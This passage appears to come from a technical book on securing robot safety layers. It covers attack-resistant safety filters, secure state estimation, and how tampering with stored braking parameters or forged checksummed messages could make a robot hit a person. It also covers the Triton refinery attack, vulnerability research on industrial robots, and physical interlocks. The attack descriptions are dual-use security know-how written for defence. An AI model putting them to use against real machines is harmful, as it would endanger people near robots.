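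A fixed allowance is wasteful if the sensors are reliable in most places and unreliable in a few. It is also hard to choose for a neural network, because a tiny change to an image can cause a large change in the network's output. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) recalculates the allowance at each step. Its method assumes that an attacker can change each value in the observation, such as the brightness of a pixel, by no more than a fixed amount.

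At each step, a verification program computes the range of states that the network could report for any image that differs from the received one by at most that amount. GUARDIAN widens this range by the network's ordinary error, then checks whether the requested command would be safe for every state in the range and for the worst disturbance. If not, it replaces the request with the command that has the best worst-case result.

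Rober and colleagues tested this on a simulated aircraft that used camera images of 8 × 16 pixels to steer along a runway and had to stay within 10 m of the centre line. An attack on the images drove the aircraft off the runway when it had no filter, but GUARDIAN kept it on. The range of possible positions briefly extended beyond the runway's edge. GUARDIAN then turned the aircraft right as sharply as possible, which was safe because it improved the situation in every possible state. Each step took about 0.03 seconds, fast enough for a system that updated ten times a second.

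Rober and colleagues also compared GUARDIAN with three other filters that allow for measurement errors. In a simple example with one state variable, two of these filters were more cautious than GUARDIAN, and the third let the system leave the safe set. When the researchers doubled the size of the attack, GUARDIAN still worked, but one of the other filters sometimes found no solution, and the other two could guarantee only that the system would stay within a region larger than the original safe set. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is a little unfair, because the other filters were not designed to resist attacks.

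GUARDIAN's proof needs two further conditions. Near the edge of the safe set, the same direction of control must improve safety for all the possible states, which engineers can check in advance. The range of possible states must also be small enough compared with the safe set, which the robot must check while running. The proof covers machines with a single control input, or ones that engineers can split into such parts. The amount of preparatory calculation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so the method in its present form wouldn't be practical for a humanoid.

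The assumed limit on the attacker is more important for security. Assuming that each pixel changes only slightly makes the mathematics easier, but a sticker or a bright light changes a few pixels by a large amount, and an intruder who controls the camera's data can replace the whole image. GUARDIAN's guarantee covers neither case unless the assumed limit is so large that the robot can hardly move.

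### Outvoting false sensors

Another approach, *secure state estimation*, assumes that only a limited number of sensors give false readings, but those readings can be wrong by any amount. It looks for states that agree with enough of the sensors by comparing the sensors' readings over several time steps with the commands sent to the motors and a model of how the machine moves.

Tan, Ong and colleagues assume in their 2024 paper that the attacker knows everything, including the true state and the defence. The attacker can set the chosen sensors to any value, but can choose at most *s* of them and can't switch to others later. The defender knows the number *s* but not which sensors are false. What the defender can work out depends on how much redundancy the sensors have:

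- If any 2*s* sensors could be removed and the rest would still determine the state, only the true state fits the readings.
- If this works only for the removal of any *s* sensors, a finite number of states may fit.
- If it doesn't work even for *s* sensors, an attacker can leave infinitely many possible states, and the defender can't detect every attack.

In the simplest case, every sensor measures the distance to the same person directly and without noise:

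| Distance sensors | At most one false | At most two false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any distance is possible | – |
| 2 | Up to two possible distances | Any distance is possible |
| 3 | True distance known | Up to three possible distances |
| 5 | True distance known | True distance known |

If two of three sensors are false, a majority vote can reject the true one, because the two false sensors can agree with each other. Tan and colleagues therefore require the filter to find a command that is safe for all the possible states, instead of choosing one of them. If two range sensors report 1.0 m and 1.5 m and either could be false, the wheeled robot has to act as if the person were 1.0 m away.

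In one simulation, a vehicle had eight sensors, two each for its position and speed in each of two directions. Three of the sensors gave false readings. Four possible states fitted the readings, and the system could not tell which was real. The filter still kept the vehicle inside its permitted square by choosing commands that were safe for all four states.

This works only while such a command exists. In a narrow corridor, if an obstacle may be on the robot's left or right, moving away from one possible position may mean moving towards the other. Tan, Sundar and colleagues say that under some attacks, no command can remove the risk.

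The calculation can also become too slow. With eight sensors of which three may be false, the computer has to consider 56 combinations. With 20 sensors of which five may be false, there are 15,504. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of this work by calculating a cautious bound on the safety condition directly from past readings and commands, without reconstructing the possible states. The filter then finds a safe command faster, but may restrict the robot more than necessary. A second version solves a small part of the original problem so that it restricts the robot less. The faster method still assumes an attacker with the same powers as before.

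These results are for linear models without sensor noise. Tan, Sundar and colleagues added limited noise to the model and tested their filter on a real drone. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the approach to nonlinear machines.

The drone had to follow a path inside a square with 6 m sides. The secure filter received eight measurements, two each for position and speed in two directions, and could tolerate one false measurement. The team falsified one position measurement in four ways: freezing it, scaling it down, shifting it by 1.5 m and adding random noise. With an ordinary safety filter, the drone left the square under every attack except random noise. After the team switched on the secure filter, the drone returned to the square and stayed there, although it kept further from one side during the shift attack.

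The experiment is encouraging but weaker evidence than it first appears. The drone carried two sets of sensors, but in these flights the second set of measurements was an exact software copy of the first, and the team falsified one of the two sets. The test therefore shows that the calculation works on a flying machine, but it provides little evidence about two real sensors that constantly disagree slightly. The flight controller that kept the drone level also still received correct readings. The proof requires the filter to have a solution at every step, which Tan and colleagues say is hard to verify in general. When the filter had no solution, they ordered the drone to hover.

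### Sensors of different kinds

Three identical laser scanners count as three sensors in the mathematics, but a single attack may work on all of them. A robot therefore needs sensors that fail for different reasons. For instance, it could combine a laser scanner with an ultrasonic sensor, because a light source that disturbs the scanner wouldn't affect the ultrasonic sensor. It could also check its wheel encoders against a motion sensor.

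Using sensors that work on different physical principles makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. Bao and colleagues cite research on objects that both a camera and a LiDAR can fail to detect. The sensors also need separate paths to the safety layer. If a laser scanner and an ultrasonic sensor send their readings through the AI controller's computer, an intruder on that computer can falsify both.

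Extra sensors are especially important for detecting people. The tests by Arnström and Teixeira, by both of Tan's teams and by Rober and colleagues all concerned the machine's own position and motion, which a model can predict well from the commands sent to its motors. A model can't predict a person's next step this way. If a false reading shows that someone has just stepped back half a metre, it may be consistent with how people move. A residual test then has little to compare the reading with, and only another sensor that can detect the person would reveal the error.

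### Which defences replace security

Most of these defences don't remove the need for computer security, although they change what it has to achieve:

| Defence | Assumed limit on the attacker | What still needs protection |
|---|---|---|
| Message authentication | Can't influence the sensor itself | The cryptographic keys and the sensor's software |
| Residual test | Stays below the alarm threshold, or sets off the alarm | The estimator, the detector and the response to an alarm |
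| Larger margin or GUARDIAN | Can change readings only by a fixed amount | Any route that would allow a larger change |
| Secure state estimation | Can falsify at most *s* sensors | The other sensors, their links and the estimator |
| Sensors of different kinds | Can't falsify all of them together | The separation between them |

Secure state estimation comes closest to replacing a security guarantee. Even if an attacker knows the whole design and can send any values from *s* sensors, the machine stays safe as long as the filter has a solution. The safety claim therefore doesn't depend on passwords, encryption or software updates for those sensors, but engineers still need to show that an attacker can't take over more than *s* sensors.

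The residual test can also make up for insecure sensors, but only if the machine's state settles by itself, its filter allows for the larger error, and its response to an alarm needs no sensors. A mobile robot doesn't meet the first condition, because its position doesn't settle by itself.

A larger margin and GUARDIAN protect least against an intruder. Both can guarantee safety when dirt, glare or a small disturbance causes an error of known size. An intruder on the sensor link can create a larger error by changing a reading, so the guarantee applies only if the manufacturer has secured the link.

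## Tampering with the safety layer itself

An attacker who can change the numbers stored in the safety layer doesn't need to falsify a sensor. The wheeled robot's monitor calculates when to brake from its stored margin, reaction time and braking rate. Suppose someone changes the braking rate from 2 to 8 m/s²:

- The calculated braking distance shrinks from 0.5625 m to 1.5² / (2 × 8) = 0.14 m, so the monitor reacts at 0.59 m instead of 1.0125 m.
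- The robot covers 0.15 m before the brakes act, which leaves 0.44 m.
- The real brakes still deliver only 2 m/s² and need 0.5625 m, so the robot hits the person at √(1.5² − 2 × 2 × 0.44), or about 0.7 m/s.

In each cycle, the monitor checks whether a robot that brakes at 8 m/s² could still stop in time. Such a robot could, so every check passes. Comparing several sensors wouldn't reveal the problem either, because all the readings are correct.

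Other stored values give these results:

| Stored braking rate | Monitor reacts at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² (correct) | 1.01 m | Stops 0.3 m from the person |
| 4 m/s² | 0.73 m | Stops 2 cm from the person |
| 5 m/s² | 0.68 m | Hits the person at 0.39 m/s |
| 8 m/s² | 0.59 m | Hits the person at 0.70 m/s |
| 20 m/s² | 0.51 m | Hits the person at 0.91 m/s |

The last row is also what would follow from the technician's typing error mentioned earlier.

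The safety filter with *α* = 2 tolerates the change to 8 m/s² better because it starts to slow the robot at about 1.34 m. If the AI controller keeps requesting 1.5 m/s, the filter hardly ever needs more braking than the real brakes can deliver, and the robot stops in time. But *α* is a stored number too. If the attacker also raises it to 100, the filter doesn't start to slow the robot until about 0.61 m, and the robot hits the person almost as fast as it does with the monitor.

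Designers can make the program refuse implausible settings. If it rejects any braking rate above 3 m/s², changing that setting alone can at worst make the robot stop 11 cm from the person. The permitted ranges must also be safe together, since a rate of 3 m/s² with a margin of zero leads to a collision at 0.87 m/s. The robot could also measure how hard it brakes at every ordinary stop and compare that with the stored rate, which would detect worn brakes as well. Neither check helps if the attacker can rewrite the program that performs it.

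### Programs, messages and updates

Replacing the safety layer's program undermines the safety claim more than changing one of its numbers, because the proof then describes software that is no longer running. The replacement could pass every command to the motors, including unsafe ones, while reporting normal operation. It could also behave correctly for months, including during every inspection, and then let one unsafe command through.

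An attacker can interfere with the safety layer's messages without changing its program or settings. For example, when a laser scanner reports a person inside the robot's stopping zone, someone on the network could replace the report with "zone clear". Even if the safety layer correctly orders full braking, an attacker could replace that order with one to continue before it reaches the motor drives.

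Software updates can change all of these things, often on every robot of the same model. Manufacturers can protect updates with digital signatures, so that the safety controller installs only software signed with the manufacturer's secret key. This stops an intruder who has reached the robot's network, but not one who has stolen the key or broken into the system that signs the updates. The controller also has to refuse older versions, because an old version with a known flaw still has a genuine signature.

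### Why a checksum doesn't identify the sender

Safety engineers already protect messages and stored programs, but mostly against accidental alteration. A common method is the checksum, a short number calculated from the content and sent or stored with it. A very simple checksum adds up the digits. A message that limits the arm to 250 mm/s would carry the checksum 2 + 5 + 0 = 7. If electrical noise turns the 2 into a 7, the digits add up to 12, and the receiver rejects the message. An attacker who wants a limit of 950 mm/s can send 950 with the matching checksum, 14, and the receiver will accept it.

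Real checksums use better formulas. With a good 32-bit checksum, a randomly garbled message has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of being accepted. An attacker can still get a forged message accepted every time, because the formula is public and the attacker can do the same calculation as the sender.

PROFIsafe, a protocol that carries safety messages over ordinary industrial networks, protects thoroughly against communication faults but does not stop an attacker. Its messages carry a checksum to detect corruption and a running number to detect lost, repeated or reordered messages. Identifiers for the sender and receiver catch a message that reaches the wrong device, and a time limit catches one that arrives late. If a check fails, the receiver goes to its safe state, so the network can be unreliable without making the machine dangerous.

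None of these checks relies on a secret. An intruder on the network can learn or work out the identifiers and the running number, then build a message that passes every check. PROFIsafe's identifiers name the sending device but don't prove that it sent the message. The protocol relies on the security of the surrounding network to protect against deliberate manipulation.

Authentication adds a secret key that only the two devices hold. The sender calculates a code from the message and the key, and the receiver repeats the calculation. Without the key, an attacker who changes the message has to guess the new code. If the code also covers the running number, the attacker can't record a genuine "zone clear" message and reuse it later.

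Someone who has taken over the scanner can still use its key. An attacker can also block messages, although the time limit then stops the robot. Authentication can also cause accidental failures. Technicians have to install a key when they replace a broken scanner, and the robot won't move if the keys don't match. A checksum needs no key, so a factory that loses money every minute the robot stands still has a practical reason to prefer one.

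### Triton

In 2017, attackers gained access to the safety controllers at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia. These Triconex controllers, made by Schneider Electric, were designed to shut down the process if it became dangerous. They were separate from the computers that ran the plant, as a robot's safety chip would be separate from its AI controller.

The attackers moved through the company's office and plant networks to the safety system and installed malware now called Triton, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). Triton changed the controllers' software in memory and gave the attackers complete remote control of the safety system. A 2019 investigation by E&E News reported that the attackers first got in because of a badly configured firewall. They compromised at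 least six controllers, but could overwrite only those left in "program" mode, the setting for loading new software.

So the assumption that the safety controllers were isolated failed in two ways. They could be reached over a network, and a switch that should have kept them from accepting new programs was in the wrong position.

The plant had an early chance to notice the intrusion in June 2017, when a Triconex unit shut down part of the complex for no obvious reason. Schneider Electric's specialists tested the unit on site and in their laboratory and found nothing very unusual, so the plant restarted. On the evening of 4 August, two emergency shutdown systems took part of the complex offline again, while the engineers in the control room saw nothing abnormal on their screens. This time investigators looked more widely and found strange traffic between the office network and the plant's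 workstations, and then the malware. Julian Gutmanis, who worked on the August investigation, later called the June inquiry "insufficient", according to CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019).

*TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* (Miller, Brubaker and colleagues, 2019) says the attackers shut the plant down inadvertently, and the FBI blames bugs in the malware. The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* (March 2022) summarises an indictment of an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute. The indictment alleges that the conspirators designed Triton to make the safety system work unsafely while it appeared normal. No court has tested the allegation, but the alleged aim is the same as in the braking example.

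The controllers did have protection against altered software. According to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, Triconex systems use checksums for their firmware and programs, and Triton disabled a check comparing two copies of the firmware. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) reports that the safety system still began its shutdown when "code validation failed". The attackers seem to have turned off one check and then tripped another by mistake.

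This can fairly count as a success for functional safety, since the controllers detected something wrong and went to a safe state without identifying the cause. But it would be unwise to rely on it, because the shutdown depended on a programming error that the attackers could have corrected before trying again. The FBI reports that after the August shutdown, the attackers regained access to a file server to collect information on how the plant had responded.

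In December 2017, Schneider Electric said of the Triton attack that the evidence pointed to an isolated incident and not to a vulnerability in Triconex, according to The Washington Times (2017). ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), a US government advisory, later listed vulnerabilities in firmware versions 10.0 to 10.4 that could let an attacker "misinform or control" the safety system. In June 2018, version 11.3 fixed the flaw that Triton had exploited, but nearly four years later the FBI warned that some plants were still using older versions.

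### Robots in the laboratory

Most of the evidence on robots comes from researchers who attacked them to find flaws. In 2017, Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues took complete control of the computer that runs a caged ABB IRB140 factory arm in a laboratory (*An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*).

That computer stored speed limits and brake characteristics, such as how long the brakes take to act, which are similar to the numbers in the braking example. ABB had encrypted the most sensitive files, but anyone with a copy of the firmware could work out the keys. The computer also accepted unsigned firmware. Quarta and colleagues describe changing the speed and brake figures as an opportunity for an attacker, but they don't report moving the arm with altered limits.

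Calibration data, another stored setting that matters for safety, corrects known errors in the sensors that measure each joint's position. If someone changes it, the controller "corrects" errors that don't exist, and the arm can move suddenly when it starts. The team prepared altered calibration files but didn't start the robot with them, because they weren't allowed to risk destroying it. A technician who normally operates the arm looked at the files and confirmed that they would damage it. In a milder test, the team halved one motor-control setting, and the arm strayed from its path by less than 2 mm, which could ruin a workpiece but would hardly injure anyone.

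In their best demonstration of danger to people, the team altered the software of the teach pendant, a handheld screen with a joystick that operators use to program the arm and see its status. The pendant displayed manual mode with the motors off while the robot was in automatic mode with the motors on. The alteration didn't change the robot's movements, but an operator who believed the display might step within reach of an arm that an attacker could start at any moment. Many safety claims for industrial robots assume that people stay away while the motors have power, and people need accurate information to do that.

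ABB patched or mitigated all of the flaws, according to the paper's appendix. The main text says only that most have a fix, and that some were hard to remove without breaking the way the controller starts up.

The attacks didn't reprogram the arm's separate safety board. The board consists mostly of relays and simple circuits, users can't program it, and the emergency stop button is wired to it. Quarta and colleagues warn that other robots lack some of this protection. On ABB's YuMi, a two-armed robot that works next to people without a cage, the operator switches between manual and automatic mode in software. The team found signs in YuMi's code that an attacker could switch the mode unnoticed, but had no YuMi to test this on.

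Researchers have also reported flaws in the safety settings of other robots that share space with people. In 2017, the security company IOActive reported that it could change the safety settings of Universal Robots arms over a network. In 2020, a public vulnerability record, CVE-2020-10276, stated that the dedicated safety controller in MiR's mobile robots had a default password that anyone could find in a manual. An intruder could use the password to load a program that no longer stopped the robot when something came too close. The robot would still navigate normally, so its owner might not notice the change until it failed to stop for someone.

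The MiR robots had a separate controller, as a careful designer would want, but a published password made the separation nearly worthless. This flaw remains on each robot until someone changes its password. Owners of either make should check their own machines, because the problems may still exist even though these reports are old.

### Has tampering injured anyone?

Triton was a real attack on a working plant, but it caused no physical damage or safety incident, according to Nozomi Networks' *New TRITON ICS Malware is Bold and Important*. It kept the plant down for more than a week. The work on the ABB, Universal Robots and MiR machines consists of researchers' demonstrations and reports of flaws, and documents no injuries.

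These few cases don't rule out the possibility that tampering has hurt someone near a robot, because tampering can be mistaken for a malfunction or an accident. After the first Triton shutdown, competent specialists examined a compromised safety controller in a laboratory and treated it as a possible malfunction. If a robot with an altered braking rate hit someone, an investigator might find sound brakes, accurate sensors and no error messages, and conclude that the person had stepped out too late for the robot to stop. To find the altered setting, the investigator would have to compare the stored settings with a trustworthy copy.

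Still, the lack of documented injuries is some evidence about how attackers behave. Someone who breaks into a factory for money can usually earn more by stopping production and demanding payment than by hurting a worker. Quarta and colleagues quote an executive of the robot manufacturer FANUC, who put the potential loss from unplanned downtime at up to $20,000 a minute. The Triton attackers had other aims, but few robot owners will face attackers with their resources. An owner deciding where to spend money can reasonably rely on what attackers usually want, but a safety layer that should work for every possible command can't.

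### Can a simple, locked controller stay secure?

A defender of safety layers can reply that all these controllers were too open. If the safety controller is small, sits in a locked cabinet, has no network connection and rarely needs an update, there is little to attack.

The evidence supports much of this reply. The Triton attackers failed to overwrite any controller that wasn't in program mode, so setting the switch correctly would have stopped even a well-funded team exploiting a previously unknown flaw. The ABB arm's safety board kept its programming even though researchers compromised everything around it. Both protections are old-fashioned and cheap, and neither depends on finding every bug in the software.

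But locks work only while people keep them locked. Engineers who turn the switch to program mode for legitimate work may forget to turn it back, or leave it there because they expect to return the next day. The FBI therefore recommends checking the keys regularly, locking the cabinets, and connecting engineering workstations only to the safety network. Schneider Electric's *Legacy Triconex Product Vulnerabilities Security Bulletin* (2020) recommends an alarm on the operators' screens whenever the switch is in program mode. This advice is sound for a refinery with a permanent control room, but a home or a small warehouse with three robots has no control room and perhaps nobody who knows that the switch exists.

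Remote support also conflicts with the lock. Many manufacturers provide it through a small industrial router, or "service box". *Rogue Robots*, by Maggi, Quarta and colleagues, reports a 2017 search that found 83,673 industrial routers exposed to the Internet, of which 5,105 required no authentication. These routers serve all kinds of industrial equipment, and the same search found only 28 exposed robots, so the count is better evidence about the quality of such routers than about the number of robots at risk. A one-way gateway, which the FBI recommends, could avoid the problem. Its hardware lets data out of the safety controller but nothing in, so the manufacturer can read the controller's error log but can't change its program.

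Safety controllers do sometimes need new software, though. In 2021, Schneider Electric disclosed several flaws in newer Triconex modules. Schneider Electric's *Triconex Models 3009 MP and TCM 4351B Security Notification* (2021) tells owners to call customer support and schedule maintenance, after which the company's engineers load new firmware and someone reinstalls the module. For an owner of one plant, this is a nuisance. For a manufacturer with 10,000 robots in homes, it could cost more than the safety chips did. (Engineers may also have to repeat part of the safety certification after a change.)

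One of these flaws gives the reply some support. It could reset a module, but only while the switch was in program mode, and the notification lists its severity as low. An owner who keeps the switch out of program mode can wait until the next planned maintenance to install the patch. A good lock therefore reduces how many patches are urgent, as well as how many ways an attacker can get in.

Rarely updating the safety layer may not remain an advantage. In *Certifying Ghosts*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) argues that AI agents find and exploit flaws so quickly that a product can pass a security assessment and become easy to attack soon afterwards, even if nobody changes it. He cites an analysis of 3,549 vulnerabilities matched with exploits, in which the median time from disclosure to exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 days in 2023 and zero in 2025. For at least half of the 2025 flaws in the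 analysis, then, an exploit existed by the day the flaw became public.

The figures leave out flaws that nobody exploited, and they describe software in general rather than small safety controllers. Mayoral-Vilches also has a commercial interest in the argument, because his company sells automated defences for robots. His argument is weakest for the simplest devices. If a chip has one input and a few hundred lines of code, faster searching may only confirm sooner that there are no flaws to find.

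The argument is stronger for devices like the Triconex controllers, which run substantial software and accept connections. Mayoral-Vilches also cites a 2024 experiment in which a GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of 15 known flaws when given their published descriptions, but only one without them. Newer agents probably need less help. If a manufacturer publishes a fix for its safety controller, the description helps attackers find robots that haven't received the fix. A robot updated once a year would be exposed for months, and one that is never updated would stay exposed for the rest of its life.

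The reply also assumes that the whole safety layer can stay the same, but people want to change its settings. Quarta and colleagues surveyed robot users and received 20 answers. About 30 per cent found the default safety measures too limiting for some purposes, and 60 per cent had customised them. The sample is tiny, but users have practical reasons to make changes. When a warehouse moves its shelves, a mobile robot needs new forbidden zones, and an arm that picks up a heavier tool may take longer to stop. If every change required a technician with a key, owners would be tempted to leave the switch in program mode.

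Designers can reduce this conflict by setting a permanent limit on each adjustable figure. The wheeled robot's braking rate depends on its brakes and tyres, not on the room, so the factory could write an upper limit for it into memory that nobody can change later. The factory could fix a minimum for the margin in the same way. The owner could then adjust both figures over the network, but only to more cautious values. An intruder who used this route could make the robot useless by having it stop three metres from everyone, but couldn't make it brake at 0.59 m.

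## Protections that do not depend on software

An intruder may be able to change the wheeled robot's speed limit over the network if a program stores it, but if the gears set the limit, someone has to open the robot and fit different ones. Only physical parts like these gears can support the strong claim that a robot is physically safe whatever its software does.

### What mechanical and electrical parts can limit

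| Part | What it limits | What it costs | How software can get back in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | Where people can be while the robot moves | People and robots can't work side by side | Through the gate's lock, or a light curtain that replaces part of the fence |
| Mechanical end stop | How far a joint can travel | Reach | It can't, if the block is strong enough |
| Low mass | Energy at a given speed | Payload and stiffness | It can't, but the robot may pick up something heavy |
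| Gearing and a small motor | Top speed and pushing force | Slow work and weak lifting | Some drives can run a motor above its rated speed |
| Spring-applied brake | Movement after power fails | Weight, and current to hold it open | Through the circuit that holds it open |
| Hardwired emergency stop | How long the motors keep their power after someone presses it | Interrupted work | Through a controller between the button and the power switch |
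| Torque cut-off circuit | The motor's ability to push | Powered braking and holding | Through a drive that accepts the command over a network |

Each part has to withstand the worst command. If the wheeled robot weighs 60 kg and hits an end stop at 1.5 m/s, the stop has to exert an average force of about 3,400 N to halt it within 2 cm.

Some parts also depend on each other. A torque cut-off stops the motors from pushing but doesn't brake the robot. If friction alone slows the robot at 0.2 m/s², it rolls another 5.6 m, so it also needs a brake. A spring-applied brake needs current to stay open, so it closes when the power fails. But if a program controls that current, an intruder can keep the brake open. The emergency stop therefore has to cut power to both the motors and the brake.

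A closed brake can be dangerous too, because it may hold the arm against someone. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, requires a way for trapped people to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the brakes.

### How much energy the robot carries

A moving robot's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. At 1.5 m/s, the 60 kg robot has ½ × 60 × 1.5² = 67.5 J. If its gears limit it to 0.25 m/s, it has at most 1.9 J, one thirty-sixth as much. Halving the mass would only halve the energy, so limiting speed is more effective. Carrying a 40 kg payload raises the energy to 112.5 J at the higher speed and 3.1 J at the lower one.

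The slow robot takes two minutes to travel down a 30 m corridor that the fast one covers in 20 seconds. Lower gearing also makes the robot stronger. The robot needs 120 N of force to accelerate at 2 m/s². If the designer keeps the same motor and gears the robot down to a sixth of its speed, it can push with up to 720 N, ignoring friction. The robot now bumps into people gently but can crush someone against a wall, so it needs a weaker motor too.

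### Why energy doesn't settle whether someone gets hurt

DGUV publishes contact limits for each part of the body. ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification for collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people, has adopted these limits. The force limits come from a review of 180 sources and are meant to prevent even minor injury. The pressure limits come from a study that measured the pressure at which 100 people began to feel pain. They are set at the third quartile, so about three quarters of the subjects had begun to feel pain at or below the limit.

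For most of the body, the limits for a brief impact are twice those for clamping. For a hand, the limit is 140 N when clamped and 280 N in a free impact. DGUV does not allow this doubling for the skull and face, and says that the layout should prevent any contact with the head.

The guide also gives a spring stiffness for each region, for use in test devices. If a rigid robot of mass *m* hits a fixed spring of stiffness *k* at speed *v*, and its motors don't push, the peak force is *v*√(*mk*). For the 60 kg robot at 0.25 m/s, this gives:

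| Region | Limit for a brief impact | Peak force | Energy that would reach the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 530 N | 0.03 J |
| Hand | 280 N | 530 N | 0.5 J |
| Chest | 280 N | 310 N | 1.6 J |
| Pelvis | 360 N | 310 N | 2.6 J |

So the pelvis is the only body part in the table for which 1.9 J is acceptable. These forces are somewhat overestimated, because the real test device includes a damping layer and a person who is free to move absorbs less of the energy. But someone standing against a wall can't move away, and the motors may keep pushing. At 1.5 m/s, every force would be six times as high.

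An arm with only 4 kg of moving mass can hit a hand at about 0.5 m/s before reaching the limit, while the 60 kg robot reaches it at 0.13 m/s. But DGUV warns that heavy workpieces usually push a robot over the limits.

Sharp objects make the energy figure even less useful. A force of 140 N through a tip of 0.1 cm² produces a pressure of 1,400 N/cm², while the clamping limits for hands and fingers lie between 190 and 300 N/cm². According to Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots asked a 2016 conference whether a force-limited robot that handles a knife is acceptable. Knowing that the motor is weak isn't enough to settle the question. Clamping also needs hardly any kinetic energy, because a slow arm can keep pressing as long as its motor has power.

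Most collaborative robots also meet these limits partly through software. DGUV notes that users can normally change the safety limits, except on miniature robots, and that someone has to change them when the robot first goes into service. Rounded edges and padding stay in place if an intruder raises the force limit, but they may not protect people enough at the higher force.

### Therac-25: when software replaced the interlocks

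The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by AECL, a company owned by the Canadian government. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and government records.

An earlier machine, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the electron beam. A computer only made it more convenient to use. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software and decided not to duplicate all of this hardware. AECL's 1983 safety analysis apparently left out programming errors. It gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy, without justifying the number.

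After two overdoses, the Canadian radiation authority asked AECL in November 1985 for additional hardware interlocks. Four more overdoses followed. In February 1986, AECL told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that the overdose the clinic had reported was impossible.

The Therac-20 had the same software error that Leveson and Turner connect with two deaths involving the Therac-25 in Tyler, Texas. Nobody had noticed the error in the Therac-20 because its hardware interlocks prevented any injury. Accidents rarely allow such a good comparison, since both machines had the error but only the Therac-20 had the interlocks.

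In 1987, AECL announced a circuit for the Therac-25 that detects an unsafe level of radiation and halts the beam after a single pulse. As Leveson and Turner point out, this protects against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors, because the circuit works regardless of what caused the unsafe level. The Therac-25 accidents involved no attacker, but the circuit would also stop an overdose that an attacker had programmed, as long as the program couldn't disable it.

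AECL had two advantages over a robot designer. One sensor can measure too much radiation, and switching off the beam doesn't hurt the patient.

### Programs inside "hardwired" products

In *The Therac-25*, a review written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson (2017) says that engineers still often replace standard hardware backups with software in medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants, and that software often controls the backups that remain.

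Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, describe a reference design by Siemens, their employer, for a modern emergency stop. The button is wired to a programmable safety controller, which opens two contactors, heavy-duty switches that disconnect the motors. The calculated rate of dangerous failures for the whole chain is 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or about one in 136 million hours. The controller and its input and output modules account for roughly two thirds of this rate, and the contactors for a fifth.

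That rate is excellent, but it covers only random failures. Anyone who could reprogram the controller could stop it from opening the contactors, however reliable they are. In a simpler circuit, the button itself interrupts the current that holds the contactors closed, without any program. The programmable version is easier to extend and can report exactly which part has failed, so a factory with 30 buttons and gates will probably choose it.

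Other products vary in the same way. Some safety relays contain only relays, while others contain a microprocessor, and an engineer can configure some of the latter from a laptop. Safe torque off, a drive function that keeps the motor from producing torque, may use two wires that disable the power electronics directly, or it may require the drive's firmware to act on a network message. A data sheet may use the word "hardwired" to describe only the cable, even if software processes the signal.

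An intruder can't tamper with a chip's firmware if nobody can change it after the chip leaves the factory, though the firmware may still contain mistakes. Buyers should therefore ask whether anyone can update the part, and whether it would still cut the power if every program in the robot that can be changed were malicious.

### When stopping is dangerous

Most of these protections end by removing power, which machinery law and standards generally treat as the way to reach a safe state. But cutting power to a walking humanoid makes it fall. If a 60 kg humanoid's centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, the fall releases about 470 J, seven times the kinetic energy of the same robot rolling at 1.5 m/s. Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap". A humanoid has to keep balancing to stand still, so its safe state depends on working software.

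One work cell uses a Unitree G1 EDU, the model whose security flaws came to light in August 2026. A certified light curtain, emergency stop button and safety controller send a stop signal to the robot by radio. On the robot, a program on an ordinary Linux computer receives the signal and commands the walking software to halt. No contactor cuts the robot's power, so an intruder who controlled that computer could ignore the emergency stop.

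The robot halts when it loses contact with the controller. The team broke the connection in four ways, such as switching off the radio access point, and tried each three times. The robot came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds in all twelve trials. This is reassuring, but an attacker who can jam the radio can trigger the stop without access to the computer.

The stop is also slow. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case time from detection to standstill at about 1.1 s. The standard for placing light curtains uses a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, at which someone could cover 1.76 m before the robot stopped, more than the cell's 1.5 m width. The 1.1 s seems to include a radio delay of only 39 ms. If an attacker delayed messages by just under 192 ms, the point at which the robot halts by itself, the stopping time would rise to 1.27 s and the distance walked to about 2 m.

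A humanoid robot may fall when it tries to stop. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a program to stop a simulated G1 humanoid safely. It succeeded in 96.4 per cent of 179,650 trials that started from moments in recorded human movements. The team then ran 59 movements, including dancing, fighting and running, and triggered the stop near the most dangerous moment of each. The robot failed to stop safely in all 30 trials of the three hardest movements and in nine of the 510 trials of the 51 easiest.

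Pressing the button at a random moment will usually produce the first result, but an attacker who can watch the robot and choose the moment may get the second.

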